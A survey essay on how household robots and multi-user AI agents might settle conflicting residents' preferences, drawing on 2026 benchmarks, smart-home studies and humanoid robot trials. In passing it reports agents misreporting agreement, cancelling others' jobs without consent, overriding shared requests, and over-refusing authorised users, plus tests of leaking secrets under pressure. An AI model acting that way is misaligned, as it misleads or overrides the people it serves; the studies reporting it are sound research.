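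Chloe has the better case about the blender, because where it goes affects whoever uses the kitchen. Ana's ownership of the flat is a good reason to let her decide whether to knock down a wall or sell, but a weaker reason to let her place the blender. Paying rent is also a poor test of who should decide. Ellickson cites census data showing that about three-quarters of the unrelated adults who live with American homeowners pay no rent, and many may contribute through childcare or other work. *Repack the Household* (2007), a reply to Ellickson, objects that his emphasis on those who supply a home's capital could discourage people from doing the work of running it.

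*RobotValues* (2026) tests household robots on conflicts between human values. Its instructions for writing test scenarios instead include everyone materially affected by the robot's immediate decision, and leave out people who merely belong to the household. This would include a guest whose suitcase the robot is about to move, but it might leave Ben out of a decision made while he was away for the night, even though he would be the one looking for the blender in the morning. A robot that decides where things are kept has to consider the people who will use them later as well as those in the room.

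On that basis, a guest staying for two nights should have little say in where the blender goes for the rest of the year. She should still be able to veto anything that would trigger her allergy tonight and stop the robot from moving her belongings. Her host may know the home better and feel responsible for her comfort, but can't be sure which of her things she needs to find in the dark.

Carers may handle more of a home's objects than some residents do. If a carer comes every morning to help Ben wash and eat, badly placed equipment could slow her down or injure her back. She may also know better than he does what he can safely reach. These are good reasons to give her scores real weight. But Ben lives with the arrangement after she leaves, and people who need care already risk having their homes arranged for their carers' convenience. A robot that learned from whoever moved the most objects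 would add to that risk. The carer should be able to veto placements that make her work unsafe, and Ben should decide the rest, even if his choices add a few minutes to her work.

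## Tests of AI agents that serve several people at once

Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe agreed on a rule for the blender, their robot would still have to keep track of who asked for what, avoid repeating what someone told it privately, and stick to the rule when one of them wanted an exception. Many recent tidying robots plan with language or vision-language models, and researchers have begun to test how well these models serve several people at once.

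The test closest to a shared home is *LUDIUS* (2026), in which a vision-language model controls a robot through six simulated household weeks, each with its own theme. Residents talk to the robot, react to what it does, and mention things it should remember on later days. All the frontier models did worst in the week about managing several people, especially when residents made competing requests. This result is directly relevant to tidying a shared home, but it does not explain why the models struggle. Most of the other tests use office tasks, which are further from tidying but make it easier to isolate causes.

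### Several people in one "user" role

Chat models read a conversation as a series of messages labelled by role. System messages hold standing instructions, and user messages hold what the user wants. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the usual formats have only one user role. If Hallie and her partner both speak to the robot, its software has to combine their words in that role, perhaps with a name before each remark. Developers also often train a model on people's preferences between answers, but they reduce those preferences to a single score, which can't show that an answer suits Hallie but annoys her partner.

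Names help the model work out who said what, but the order of the remarks could still influence it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,080 tasks with conflicting instructions, such as two ways of naming the fields in a file. When the two conflicting lines were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first, depending on the model and its settings. When the lines were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of replies flagged the conflict or hedged.

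One line was the user's instruction and the other was a note the agent had supposedly saved earlier, so neither came from a second resident. It is therefore an inference that the order in which a robot's software lists the residents could affect where the coat goes, and nobody seems to have tested it in a home. If the software always listed the account holder first, she might win most disagreements without anyone having chosen that rule.

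Shuffling the names would give Hallie and her partner equal chances, but the coat might then go to the closet on some evenings and stay on the sofa on others, for no reason either of them could see. The robot could instead run each request twice, once with the names in each order. If the results differed, it could ask the couple what to do.

Keeping the rule out of the language model would be simpler. The model could turn each resident's words into scores separately, and an ordinary program could add them up. The model might still misunderstand Ben, but the order of the names could no longer determine the result.

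### Following a ranking that someone else chose

Yang and colleagues describe the job of an agent with several users as choosing the permitted action with the highest weighted sum, as in the blender example. They do not study how to choose the weights. In each of the three tasks in their benchmark, Muses-Bench, they set the rule themselves and test whether a model follows it.

In the first task, office workers with different levels of authority give an assistant instructions. For example, a chief executive tells it to halt development of a new AI model and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue development and post updates to a personal blog. When instructions conflict, the assistant should follow the person with more authority. It is scored on which requests it accepts, then on whether it carries them out correctly. The other two tasks are guarding confidential information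 and arranging meetings. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, and the table gives scores out of 100 for six of them.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Guarding information | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
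| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 | 64.4 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

The best models nearly always chose the right requests, but nearly all models were worse at carrying them out when users' instructions conflicted. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 91.2 for GLM-5.3 and from 92.4 to 82.0 for Qwen3.5-397B. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 for choosing requests, 20 points more than the later GPT-5.4. If a manufacturer replaced the model in a household robot, the robot might start following different people's requests even though no resident had changed a setting.

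Assumptions about who is in charge can also affect whose instructions a model follows. In a follow-up with four models, Yang and colleagues showed job titles beside the authority levels and gave the most junior title the highest authority. Three models followed the stated levels about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points. Similar assumptions about families might lead a model to favour a parent over a teenager even on the teenager's own shelf, but the office test only suggests that possibility.

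Laddha and colleagues also stated priorities outright by numbering the instructions from 1 to 6 and telling the models that lower numbers take priority. No model kept even two ranks in the right order in as many as 95% of its usable replies. At least with these models, a robot that is supposed to put Ana's instructions first would therefore need a more reliable mechanism than a sentence telling it to do so.

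Standing rules had a similar weakness. A household might put its agreement about the sofa in the system message so that it applies to every request. When such a rule conflicted with a later instruction, the older Qwen 3 models followed the rule in only 6% to 17% of the replies that followed one or the other, and the newer Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to give these rules priority, followed them in 63% and 76%. The residents should be able to change their agreement, but neither partner should be able to override it by accident. With a model like Qwen, either could often do so by making a conflicting request later.

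A high score on Muses-Bench shows that a robot could obey Ana as the account holder, but not that it should. Yang and colleagues write that their fixed hierarchy is not a recommendation. They think authority in real use should come from an explicit policy based on factors such as ownership and consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

### Private answers and missing ones

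A robot that asks residents separately what they want has to be careful with their answers. In the second task, the assistant guards information, such as a salary database, that only some users are allowed to see. Other users may try to get it by falsely claiming to have permission, pressuring the assistant or playing a role.

Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol kept secrets almost perfectly but scored 60.4 for serving people who were entitled to an answer. A household robot with the first problem might tell Alice that Liam wants her half of the counter, and one with the second might not tell Hallie where it had put her own coat.

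Other people's presence caused some of this excessive caution. Yang and colleagues reran the same conversations on four models with only one person talking to the assistant. All four served authorised users better, GPT-5.2 by 39 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept secrets better, but the other three leaked more.

These results are only a warning for a tidying robot. Most residents will not use fake credentials to learn their partner's private answers. But the test conversations lasted ten rounds, while a household robot could spend years with people who are curious about each other. Withholding each resident's private answers from the model while it talks to someone else would be safer than telling it to be discreet.

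Arranging meetings is closer to deciding where to keep a shared blender, because the assistant must hear from everyone before it acts. Participants may not say when they are free unless it asks. GLM-5.3, the best model in this test, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, announced that everyone agreed although one participant had said the time was impossible. A robot that made this mistake could move the blender to the pantry after hearing from Ana and Ben, and tell Chloe that the matter was settled.

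Yang and colleagues then kept the same participants and calendars but had a single organiser answer for everybody. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models they tested. This is good evidence that dealing with several people was hard in itself, apart from the difficulty of finding a suitable time. A household could make the robot's job easier by appointing one person to answer for everyone, but that person would then control what the others appear to want.

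Language models also played the participants, and success fell when a weaker model played them, so the exact rates matter less than the comparison. Real people in a kitchen might express themselves more clearly than the simulated participants, or they might change their minds halfway through.

### Instructions that conflict with a model's defaults

Even when only one instruction applies, a model may not follow it. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested 10 vision-language models on 8,707 pictured household scenes. In each scene, a robot must choose among several reasonable actions that favour different values. In one, a robot is sorting the contents of a storage area into bins for donation or disposal when its owner stops to look through a box of mementos. The robot could continue with the other boxes, wait, or ask what she wants to keep.

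Han and colleagues first let the models choose freely. They ranked the values by counting each choice as a win for the value behind the chosen action over the values behind the others. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines) generally ranked high, while privacy ranked low. A tidying robot handles letters, medicines and underwear, so giving privacy little weight by default could cause trouble even when residents agree.

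Next, they told the models which value to put first. When the instruction matched the model's default choice, the models picked a correct action 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted, they were right only 13% to 25% of the time, and wrong about 80% of the time on average. Random picks would have been right about 20% of the time. The default choice was always wrong in these cases, so a model that ignored the instruction would have scored close to zero. The instruction therefore changed what the models chose, but it led them to the right action no more often than chance.

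Some of the errors came from misjudging which value an action served. But even when a model correctly identified the value behind an action, it followed a conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time. Most of these models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of their data, its accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 18% to 78%. The trained model still took the value to favour from its instructions, so a household could change that value without retraining the robot.

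However, the correct answers are based on first-person reactions that language models wrote for everyone affected. Language models also wrote the scenes and possible actions, and Han and colleagues used a language model to work out from the reactions which value each action served. People checked samples of the material and all the pictures, but no real residents said what they would want. A model could therefore score well by learning how other models imagine people react.

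The test's instructions also name a value without specifying whose interests it should serve, though about 37% of the pictures show two or more people. "Put privacy first" would not settle whether a robot should hide Liam's medicine from guests or leave it where he can find it without asking Alice. The results are therefore relevant to whether a robot would follow a household's instructions, but provide little evidence of how it would choose between residents.

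### Weighing residents' reasons

A robot could use a method designed for conflicts between people instead of relying on a model's defaults. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* describes one that weighs reasons for and against each option. Its example is a robot that tests how frail an older person is. When a test goes wrong, the carer and the person receiving care may disagree about whether to repeat it.

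Every argument, including each option, starts with a base score τ between 0 and 1. Arguments can support or attack one another. For any argument, the program calculates

*E* = total strength of its supporters − total strength of its attackers

and then its own strength:

τ + (1 − τ) × *E*² / (1 + *E*²) if *E* is above 0

τ − τ × *E*² / (1 + *E*²) if *E* is 0 or below

Support pushes the strength towards 1, and attacks push it towards 0. The robot chooses the strongest option and may ask for more input if there is a tie.

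Suppose the carer gives two reasons for repeating the test: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people deserve a second chance. The person receiving care gives one reason against, which is lack of time. All base scores are 0.5. Each of the carer's reasons supports "repeat" and attacks "don't repeat", and the other person's reason does the opposite. For "repeat", *E* is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its strength is

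0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.6

"Don't repeat" gets 0.4, so the robot plans to repeat the test. Then the person loses their balance. This supports a new argument, that they might fall, and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. That argument attacks "repeat", so *E* drops to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. "Repeat" now has a strength of 0.495 and "don't repeat" 0.505, so the robot decides not to repeat the test.

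The robot's own observations can matter more than what each person wants. When the researchers tried every combination of the arguments on their list, the robot decided against repeating in 92.2% of combinations where the carer opposed it and 83.2% where the carer favoured it. Some combinations are far more likely than others, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how much designers influence the outcome by choosing which observations count. For a robot in a living room, designers might include an argument that a coat on the floor is a tripping hazard.

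The same formula can be applied to the coat on the sofa. Hallie might give two reasons for moving it to the closet, that she wants to sit down and that the coat has been on the sofa for days. Her partner might give one reason for leaving it there, that he is going out soon. The closet would then win by 0.6 to 0.4, as "repeat" did. If her partner added a second reason, such as that the closet is full, the options would tie at 0.5.

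But suppose he answers Hallie instead, by pointing out that he only put the coat there an hour ago. This attacks her second reason and reduces its strength from 0.5 to 0.4. For the closet, *E* is then 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.4, and its strength is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 / 1.16 = 0.57

The closet still wins. Showing that Hallie's reason is false helps her partner much less than thinking of another reason. The researchers found the same pattern in their own case, where arguments directly about an option had roughly ten times the influence of arguments about other arguments. With equal base scores, the method favours whoever can give the most separate reasons. In many homes that could be the resident who has thought most about the room, usually the person who does most of the tidying.

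Unequal base scores could correct this, but somebody has to set them. The researchers warn that giving a carer's arguments more weight because of her expertise could reduce the other person's autonomy. They also suggest that future versions should detect users who manipulate the result. The case study illustrates the method with arguments collected from health professionals and people receiving care, but the researchers have not yet tested the method in real disagreements. The method is useful for tidying mainly because, unlike a single total of the residents' scores, it would show them which reason decided the outcome, so they could challenge it.

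### One agent for everyone or one for each resident

In all these designs, one robot listens to everyone. Each resident might instead have a personal phone assistant that gives orders to a shared robot. Chandra and Navneet argue for a single household agent in *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), and they built a prototype app called AgoraNest. The app recognises people by voice, adapts its language to children and older adults, and tries to settle conflicting requests. In one trial at midnight, a child wanted noisy play and another family member wanted to celebrate, while two others wanted quiet.

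Thirty-six people from three families tried the app and gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5 in a ten-question survey. This is weak evidence that the app resolves conflicts fairly, because people used it for only one or two sessions and might feel differently after losing the same argument every week. The average could also be this high even if one person in each family was unhappy. The app sends parents a nightly report on what their children have used it for, which the parents may have liked more than the children did.

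The technical results are no more reliable. Chandra and Navneet report fairness scores of 90% for their system and 85% for a group of agents in the abstract, but 82% and 61% in the introduction. When their automated judge returned no usable score, a simple program supplied one, and its lowest possible score for trust and safety was 60 out of 100. They also compared their own specially trained model with teams of different models, so the difference in scores could come from the models rather than from using a single agent.

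Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, made a cleaner comparison by using the same model in both arrangements. In 77 scenarios, several people needed something scarce, such as computing time, clinic appointments or money for a group food order. Either one agent served everybody, or each person had an agent and the agents could usually message each other. The study tested up to five models in each setting.

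On average, the groups did worse with separate agents in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. In the food orders and travel bookings, one person made a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents.

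The separate agents often failed because they acted before reading their messages. In the orders and bookings, the request had nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had seen it only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked the final order until the agent had read every waiting message. When they repeated runs in which Claude Opus 5 had failed, 73% honoured the request with the block, compared with 46% without it.

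A household robot could follow the same rule and check for unread messages from any resident before it moves something shared. The residents would not have to agree on weights or priorities first. The rule would not help with Lesley's partner's papers, though, because he has never sent anyone a message about them.

In the clinic, agents handled fewer cases successfully when information was spread across them. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived in separate calls, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 57% of cases with separate agents and 93% with a single agent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the rates were 93% and 97%. At home, Hallie's assistant might have been told that the fruit is going to a friend's house, while her partner's has been told that he needs his coat at eight. A robot that got information from only one of them would put the wrong things away.

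Separate agents also undid what others wanted. In about two-thirds to three-quarters of the runs with group orders and bookings, at least one agent changed the shared order against the request. Something similar could happen with a coat if Hallie's agent told the robot to put it in the closet and her partner's agent told the robot to move it back to the sofa. But the study used shared carts and calendars, where compromises were available, and did not involve a robot. It suggests that tidying robots could have this problem, but doesn't show how common it would be.

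A single agent would not necessarily be fair either. The one in these tests heard every request and had no reason to favour anyone, while a household's robot may answer to the account holder. Paliskara and colleagues also measured success in the computing task by the total value of the finished work, which does not show how that value was achieved. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than runs in which it did not.

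## Automated devices and robots in shared homes

None of these tests involved people who had to live with the results. The best evidence about that comes from homes with robot vacuums and smart-home devices, where one resident often sets up a machine and the others have to put up with it.

### Making room for a robot vacuum

The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, went on sale in 2002. Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo studied Roombas in people's homes and reported in 2006 that owners cleaned more often and grew attached to the machine. In *Housewives or Technophiles?* (2008), Sung, Grinter and colleagues surveyed 379 owners to find out how common such changes were. The number who vacuumed every day rose from 22 to 37, although nearly two in three owners still did some vacuuming by hand.

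Forty-eight percent of owners altered their homes to help the robot, for example by clearing away wires, moving furniture or tucking in the tassels of a rug. At least 38 of them did this before running the robot for the first time. A tidying robot may need similar help. If it can't open a stiff drawer or reach a top shelf, the household might stop using those places and end up with an order that no resident preferred.

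In the survey, 89 men lived with other people and were the main users of their Roomba, but only 27 of them had been responsible for vacuuming before. The other 62 seem to have taken over the job once a robot did most of it. The survey does not show who picked the socks and toys off the floor first. It also relied on one person's account of each home, and more than 90% of respondents came from the San Francisco page of Craigslist. Among owners who gave Roombas as presents, 41 had given them only to women and 7 only to men, which suggests that many people still associated vacuuming with women.

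For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) gave Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta and visited them repeatedly over six months. Most households settled into a routine after about two months, and then found that routine hard to describe. One woman said she didn't keep track of how she used the Roomba any more than she did with her fridge. The researchers got people talking again by having them sort stickers of household appliances by how useful and pleasant the appliances were. Some participants learned for the first time what their spouse or children thought of the machines.

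If residents quickly get used to a tidying robot, they may stop thinking of how it tidies as something they could change. Asking each of them about it after a few weeks would make sense, when they have seen what the robot does but still notice it.

### Pilots and passengers

A smart home gives people more to disagree about than a Roomba does, because somebody has to link the lights, heating, door locks and other devices and decide when each should act. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the people who introduce new functions "pilot users" and those who don't "passenger users". Through a survey and one-hour interviews, they found that this division is common in homes with several users. The devices reflect the pilot's values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit them into their daily lives.

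The pilot is usually the account holder but may not be the main tidier. If Hallie's partner bought and set up a tidying robot, he would be the pilot in a living room that Hallie keeps in order. The robot might then learn her placements by watching the room but follow his rules about when to act. In another home, one person could be both pilot and main tidier, and the other residents would have little influence over the placements the robot learns or the rules it follows.

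Smart-home products are part of the problem. They are often poorly suited to multiple users and sometimes lack basic access control, according to *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019). But *You, Me, and IoT* (2022), which combined 13 interviews with a survey of 508 people in the United States, found that connected devices brought benefits as well as costs to relationships in shared homes.

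### Air conditioning, hot water and lights in 21 families

In *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how Taiwanese families settle disagreements about energy use. The participants were 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12, from 21 families. Each visit lasted about three hours. The family showed the researchers around, then parents drew floor plans and children drew the devices they used. The researchers interviewed parents and children separately, then brought them together to reconstruct a disagreement with storyboards and design something that might have helped.

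The study's participants did not disagree about where objects belong, so applying its findings to tidying is an inference. A thermostat and a tidying robot both change a shared space according to somebody's settings, and residents differ in what they can tolerate. But a room has one shared temperature, while a tidying robot makes separate decisions about hundreds of objects, many of them owned by a particular person.

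Brandon, an engineer in one of the families, limits the water heater to 42°C because he thinks heating water and then mixing it with cold is wasteful. His wife Ashley grew up with hotter showers and raises the limit to 50°C in winter. When he next showers, he turns it back down. She has sometimes found out only after undressing. Eventually she gave in and got used to adjusting the heater before every shower. A device that learned from the usual setting could easily settle on 42°C, because Ashley raises it only when she needs it.

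Brandon also scheduled the air conditioner in their daughter's bedroom, to save electricity without anyone having to think about it. But their daughter doesn't fall asleep at the same time every night, so each night Ashley waits until she is asleep and starts the automatic shutoff by hand. If Ashley forgets, Brandon finds the air conditioner running in the morning and messages her about it.

Hong and colleagues found this pattern in many of the families. Fathers more often configured devices, and mothers more often adjusted them when the settings didn't fit what was happening. Ten fathers had scheduled the air conditioning in their children's bedrooms. Only eight fathers took part, so the researchers must have heard about at least two of these schedules from someone else. They spoke to only one parent in 19 of the 21 families. The division of work is plausible and matches other research on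 housework, but a father might have described some of the episodes differently.

Some parents used their control over a device to limit what others could do. Tyler sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights by voice in the morning. She thought the voice assistant was broken, so she couldn't object to a decision she didn't know had been made. Heather could change the air-conditioning schedule only on her husband's phone, though he does not seem to have been trying to keep her out.

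Children had the least formal control but influenced what happened in other ways. Mia, whose family called her the air-conditioning controller, told her mother off for leaving it on. One morning she noticed that a gas flame had been burning all night under a pan her father had left to dry, and after that she and her mother supervised him. Noah and his mother, Samantha, ran an experiment to convince his father that a very low setting only kept the air conditioner running. Eight-year-old Henry gained influence because Google Home recognised his speech better than that of anyone else in his family. When it didn't respond to his mother, Megan, she asked Henry to repeat the command. He thought it should recognise ten voices instead of two, so that people wouldn't always have to ask him.

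Visitors also affected the arrangements. One grandmother, who was not used to automated devices, switched off an air conditioner by hand, and the family noticed only when its schedule failed and the room got hot. Another turned off lights that her grandsons had left on. Their mother, Melissa, was trying to teach them to do it themselves by punishing them when they forgot, and she doubted that the grandmother knew this. A robot that picked up every toy could similarly interfere with a parent's efforts to teach a child to tidy.

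### What a family shares and what it disputes

Hong and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of value in these homes. A collective good is one that the family broadly agrees on. Thrift came closest, since every family talked about not wasting energy, and 18 parents described it as a virtue that families pass down. Plural and contestable goods, such as comfort, safety and enjoyment, are those on which family members legitimately differ. For example, Ethan likes to sing and play with the water in the shower until he loses track of time. His mother, waiting outside, considers this a waste and gets increasingly angry.

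The two kinds of good raise different problems for a designer. With a contestable good, one person's position can become the default, and the others may lose the chance to challenge it. Automating a collective good can take away the practice through which people learn it. For example, a light that switches itself off saves as much electricity as a child who remembers to do it, but a child who relies on that light doesn't learn the habit.

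The distinction is harder to apply to a particular setting. Ashley and Brandon both dislike waste, but he thinks she wastes hot water, and she suspects that his many gadgets push up the bill. Hallie and her partner could likewise both want a tidy living room but disagree about whether a coat on the sofa makes it untidy. If they both asked a robot to keep the room tidy, their requests still wouldn't specify what to do with the coat.

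### The case for keeping disagreement visible

Hong and colleagues argue that once someone turns a preference into a schedule, it can look like a decision the whole household made. They want devices to show where settings came from. A cooling rule might show whose comfort it serves, and a record of changes might show who overrode it and why. The household could also have to reconfirm its defaults from time to time so that they don't continue unnoticed.

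These proposals draw on "adversarial design", an approach developed by Carl DiSalvo, who had co-written the early Roomba study. It aims to keep conflicts of interest visible so that people can argue about them, rather than to remove them through design. Hong and colleagues also cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who treats legitimate disagreement as a lasting part of collective life. They think family members can revise the family's values by arguing with and correcting one another, and that children should be able to take part.

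For a tidying robot, this would mean contestable settings, which every affected resident can see, question and have changed. Hallie's partner might see in the robot's rules that it moves coats from the sofa to the closet after two hours, that Hallie asked for this in March, and that he can object. Listing every object separately would be impractical, but rules about coats or a particular shelf would keep the list short enough to read and still give residents something specific to dispute.

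Visibility would also have drawbacks. If Lesley, who silently clears away her partner's papers, gave the job to a robot, he would be able to see her objection. He could then respond to it, but she may have had good reasons for keeping quiet. A record of who objected to what could endanger a resident who is afraid of another. The robot could show everyone the rule and let them challenge it without naming the person who asked for it, though in a household of two it would be obvious who that was.

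### The case for letting automation end the argument

Many people want automated devices so that they can stop having these discussions. When Hong and colleagues asked families to imagine future technology, Tyler answered, "The best way is no communication." He already had sensors and devices that triggered one another, and he wanted them to work without anyone giving commands or negotiating. Several other fathers suggested lights that respond to movement or devices that switch themselves off in empty rooms.

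Mothers and children wanted relief from arguments as well. Samantha asked Noah whether a robot would be better than his mother at reminding him, and he agreed "because it is not a person". She liked the idea because a robot doesn't nag. Abigail, Henry's sister, designed a watch that would remind her every twenty minutes that she was still in the shower and start screaming if she didn't get out.

A system that keeps everything open to negotiation could also add to the household work of the people who already do most of it. Melissa said that reminding her children goes on all day, every day. If a robot asked the family to reconfirm its rules, somebody would have to notice the request, explain it to the children and remind anyone who hadn't answered. This would often be the mother, since mothers usually monitor household decisions.

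Designers should take this reply seriously, especially for rules that everyone accepts. A family that has agreed to keep shoes off the stairs shouldn't have to discuss it every evening, and a reminder from a robot may annoy people less than one from a parent. But the reply is much weaker when the residents haven't agreed. Tyler avoided a conversation about the lights by disabling a control, and his wife thought it was faulty. Samantha's proposed controls would enforce a temperature range that her husband might not accept. Automation can also fail to end the argument, as when Brandon's schedule led to messages about Ashley forgetting the shutoff.

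Mia's mother asked, "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" She thought technology could help only after the family had agreed on matters such as what temperature was comfortable and whether children could choose it in their own rooms. She didn't expect everyone to be satisfied, because people who live together always have to compromise. She didn't want formal meetings about it either, and laughed when the researchers asked how her family discussed saving energy.

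Reconfirming the rules need not take long. If, to use invented figures, a robot has 40 rules and asks two residents about each one four times a year, at 15 seconds per answer the couple would spend 80 minutes a year between them. It is harder to decide what should happen when one of them doesn't answer. If unconfirmed rules lapse, Hallie's partner can end her rule about coats by ignoring the question, but if they continue, she keeps it without his agreement. So the household would have to choose a fallback for missing answers as well as for open disagreements.

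The robot could instead reopen a rule only when the residents' behaviour suggests a dispute, for example after someone has reversed the same move three times. This would have caught the disagreement over the water heater early. It would miss people who give up after one attempt, so a household might combine it with a short review once or twice a year.

Residents also need a way to suspend a rule without renegotiating it. Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), in *Control in Context*, recommend that smart homes make it easier to switch between ways of controlling them. With a tidying robot, this could be as simple as a button that keeps it out of the living room for an evening. A resident halfway through a jigsaw puzzle could press it without asking anyone to change the rule about clearing the table.

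### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Companies are now preparing to sell robots that could handle the coat itself. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, makes a humanoid called NEO. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that NEO was due to reach American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or a subscription of $499 a month. It would not be fully autonomous at first, and human operators would control it. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

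NEO's hands can sense touch and control how hard they grip. But Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can take on everyday chores.

Figure, an American competitor, has published a test of how well its humanoid robot works without an operator. On 17 September 2026, it introduced Helix 2.5, a neural network that controls the robot. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels without any new training. Figure had trained it on these tasks elsewhere, but not in these homes or with these objects.

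腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026) gives the scoring rules. To pass the living-room task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It got no credit for a partly finished job, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version not first trained on Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour completed 9%.

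These are strong results for a robot in homes it has never seen. If it finished the living-room task as often as the three tasks overall, and had the same independent chance of success with each of 14 toys, it would have handled about 96% of the toys correctly (0.96^14 ≈ 0.56). ContextSortLM matched only 59% of people's own placements on PARSEC. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that a robot may soon be better at carrying things to a given place than at working out which place a resident wants.

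Every toy in Figure's living-room task belonged in the basket, so that second problem did not arise. In a family home, a child might want to leave a half-built castle on the floor until the next day, and a parent might agree. To pass Figure's test, a robot would have had to take the castle apart.

The company's earlier demonstrations also presented tidying as a physical challenge. In *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, Figure said living rooms are difficult because objects are scattered unpredictably, furniture leaves narrow paths and many actions take both hands. *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* calls homes "shared spaces" in the sense that people, objects and other robots are constantly moving in them. Two of Figure's humanoids reset a bedroom together in under two minutes, hanging up clothes and putting away headphones. The robots were working towards the same goal, but two people who share a bedroom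 might not be.

### Whose instructions the robot and its operator follow

Before buying one of these robots, the members of a household should find out who will be able to command it. Experience with smart homes suggests several things to look for in the manual and terms of service.

| What happened in a smart home | What to find out about a tidying robot |
|---|---|
| Heather could change a schedule only on her husband's phone | Whether each resident can give orders and change rules from a separate profile |
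| Google Home understood Henry better than his mother | Whether the robot can tell residents apart and responds equally well to all of them |
| Tyler's wife mistook a disabled control for a fault | Whether the robot tells residents when somebody has restricted what they can ask for |
| A grandmother switched off the air conditioning and its schedule failed | Whether a guest can stop the robot, and whether it tells the household afterwards |

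Even if Hallie and her partner each had a separate profile, the robot might still follow whichever of them had set it up. It would also need a rule for conflicting orders, and both of them should be able to see that rule.

A remote operator adds a person to the chain of command. Suppose Hallie's partner books a session for the robot to clear the living room, and his coat is on the sofa. The operator could defer to the person who made the booking, apply a household rule stored in the account, or do what seems sensible. An operator doing what seems sensible would probably put the coat in a closet, but where objects with no obvious place ended up could depend on who was working that day.

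A human operator may be better than a program at recognising a half-finished puzzle or a letter somebody has left out on purpose. This helps only if the operator is free to leave things alone. A company that judged operators by how clear the room looked afterwards would encourage them to put everything away.

The operator may also see letters, medicines and whoever is at home. The account holder may have agreed to this without asking the other residents, and a guest may not know anyone is watching. At a minimum, the robot should clearly show when an operator is connected and let anyone in the room end the session. Its list of moved objects could also show who gave each instruction and whether a person or a program chose where the object went. If the coat disappeared, Hallie's partner could then find out whether to raise it with Hallie or with the company.
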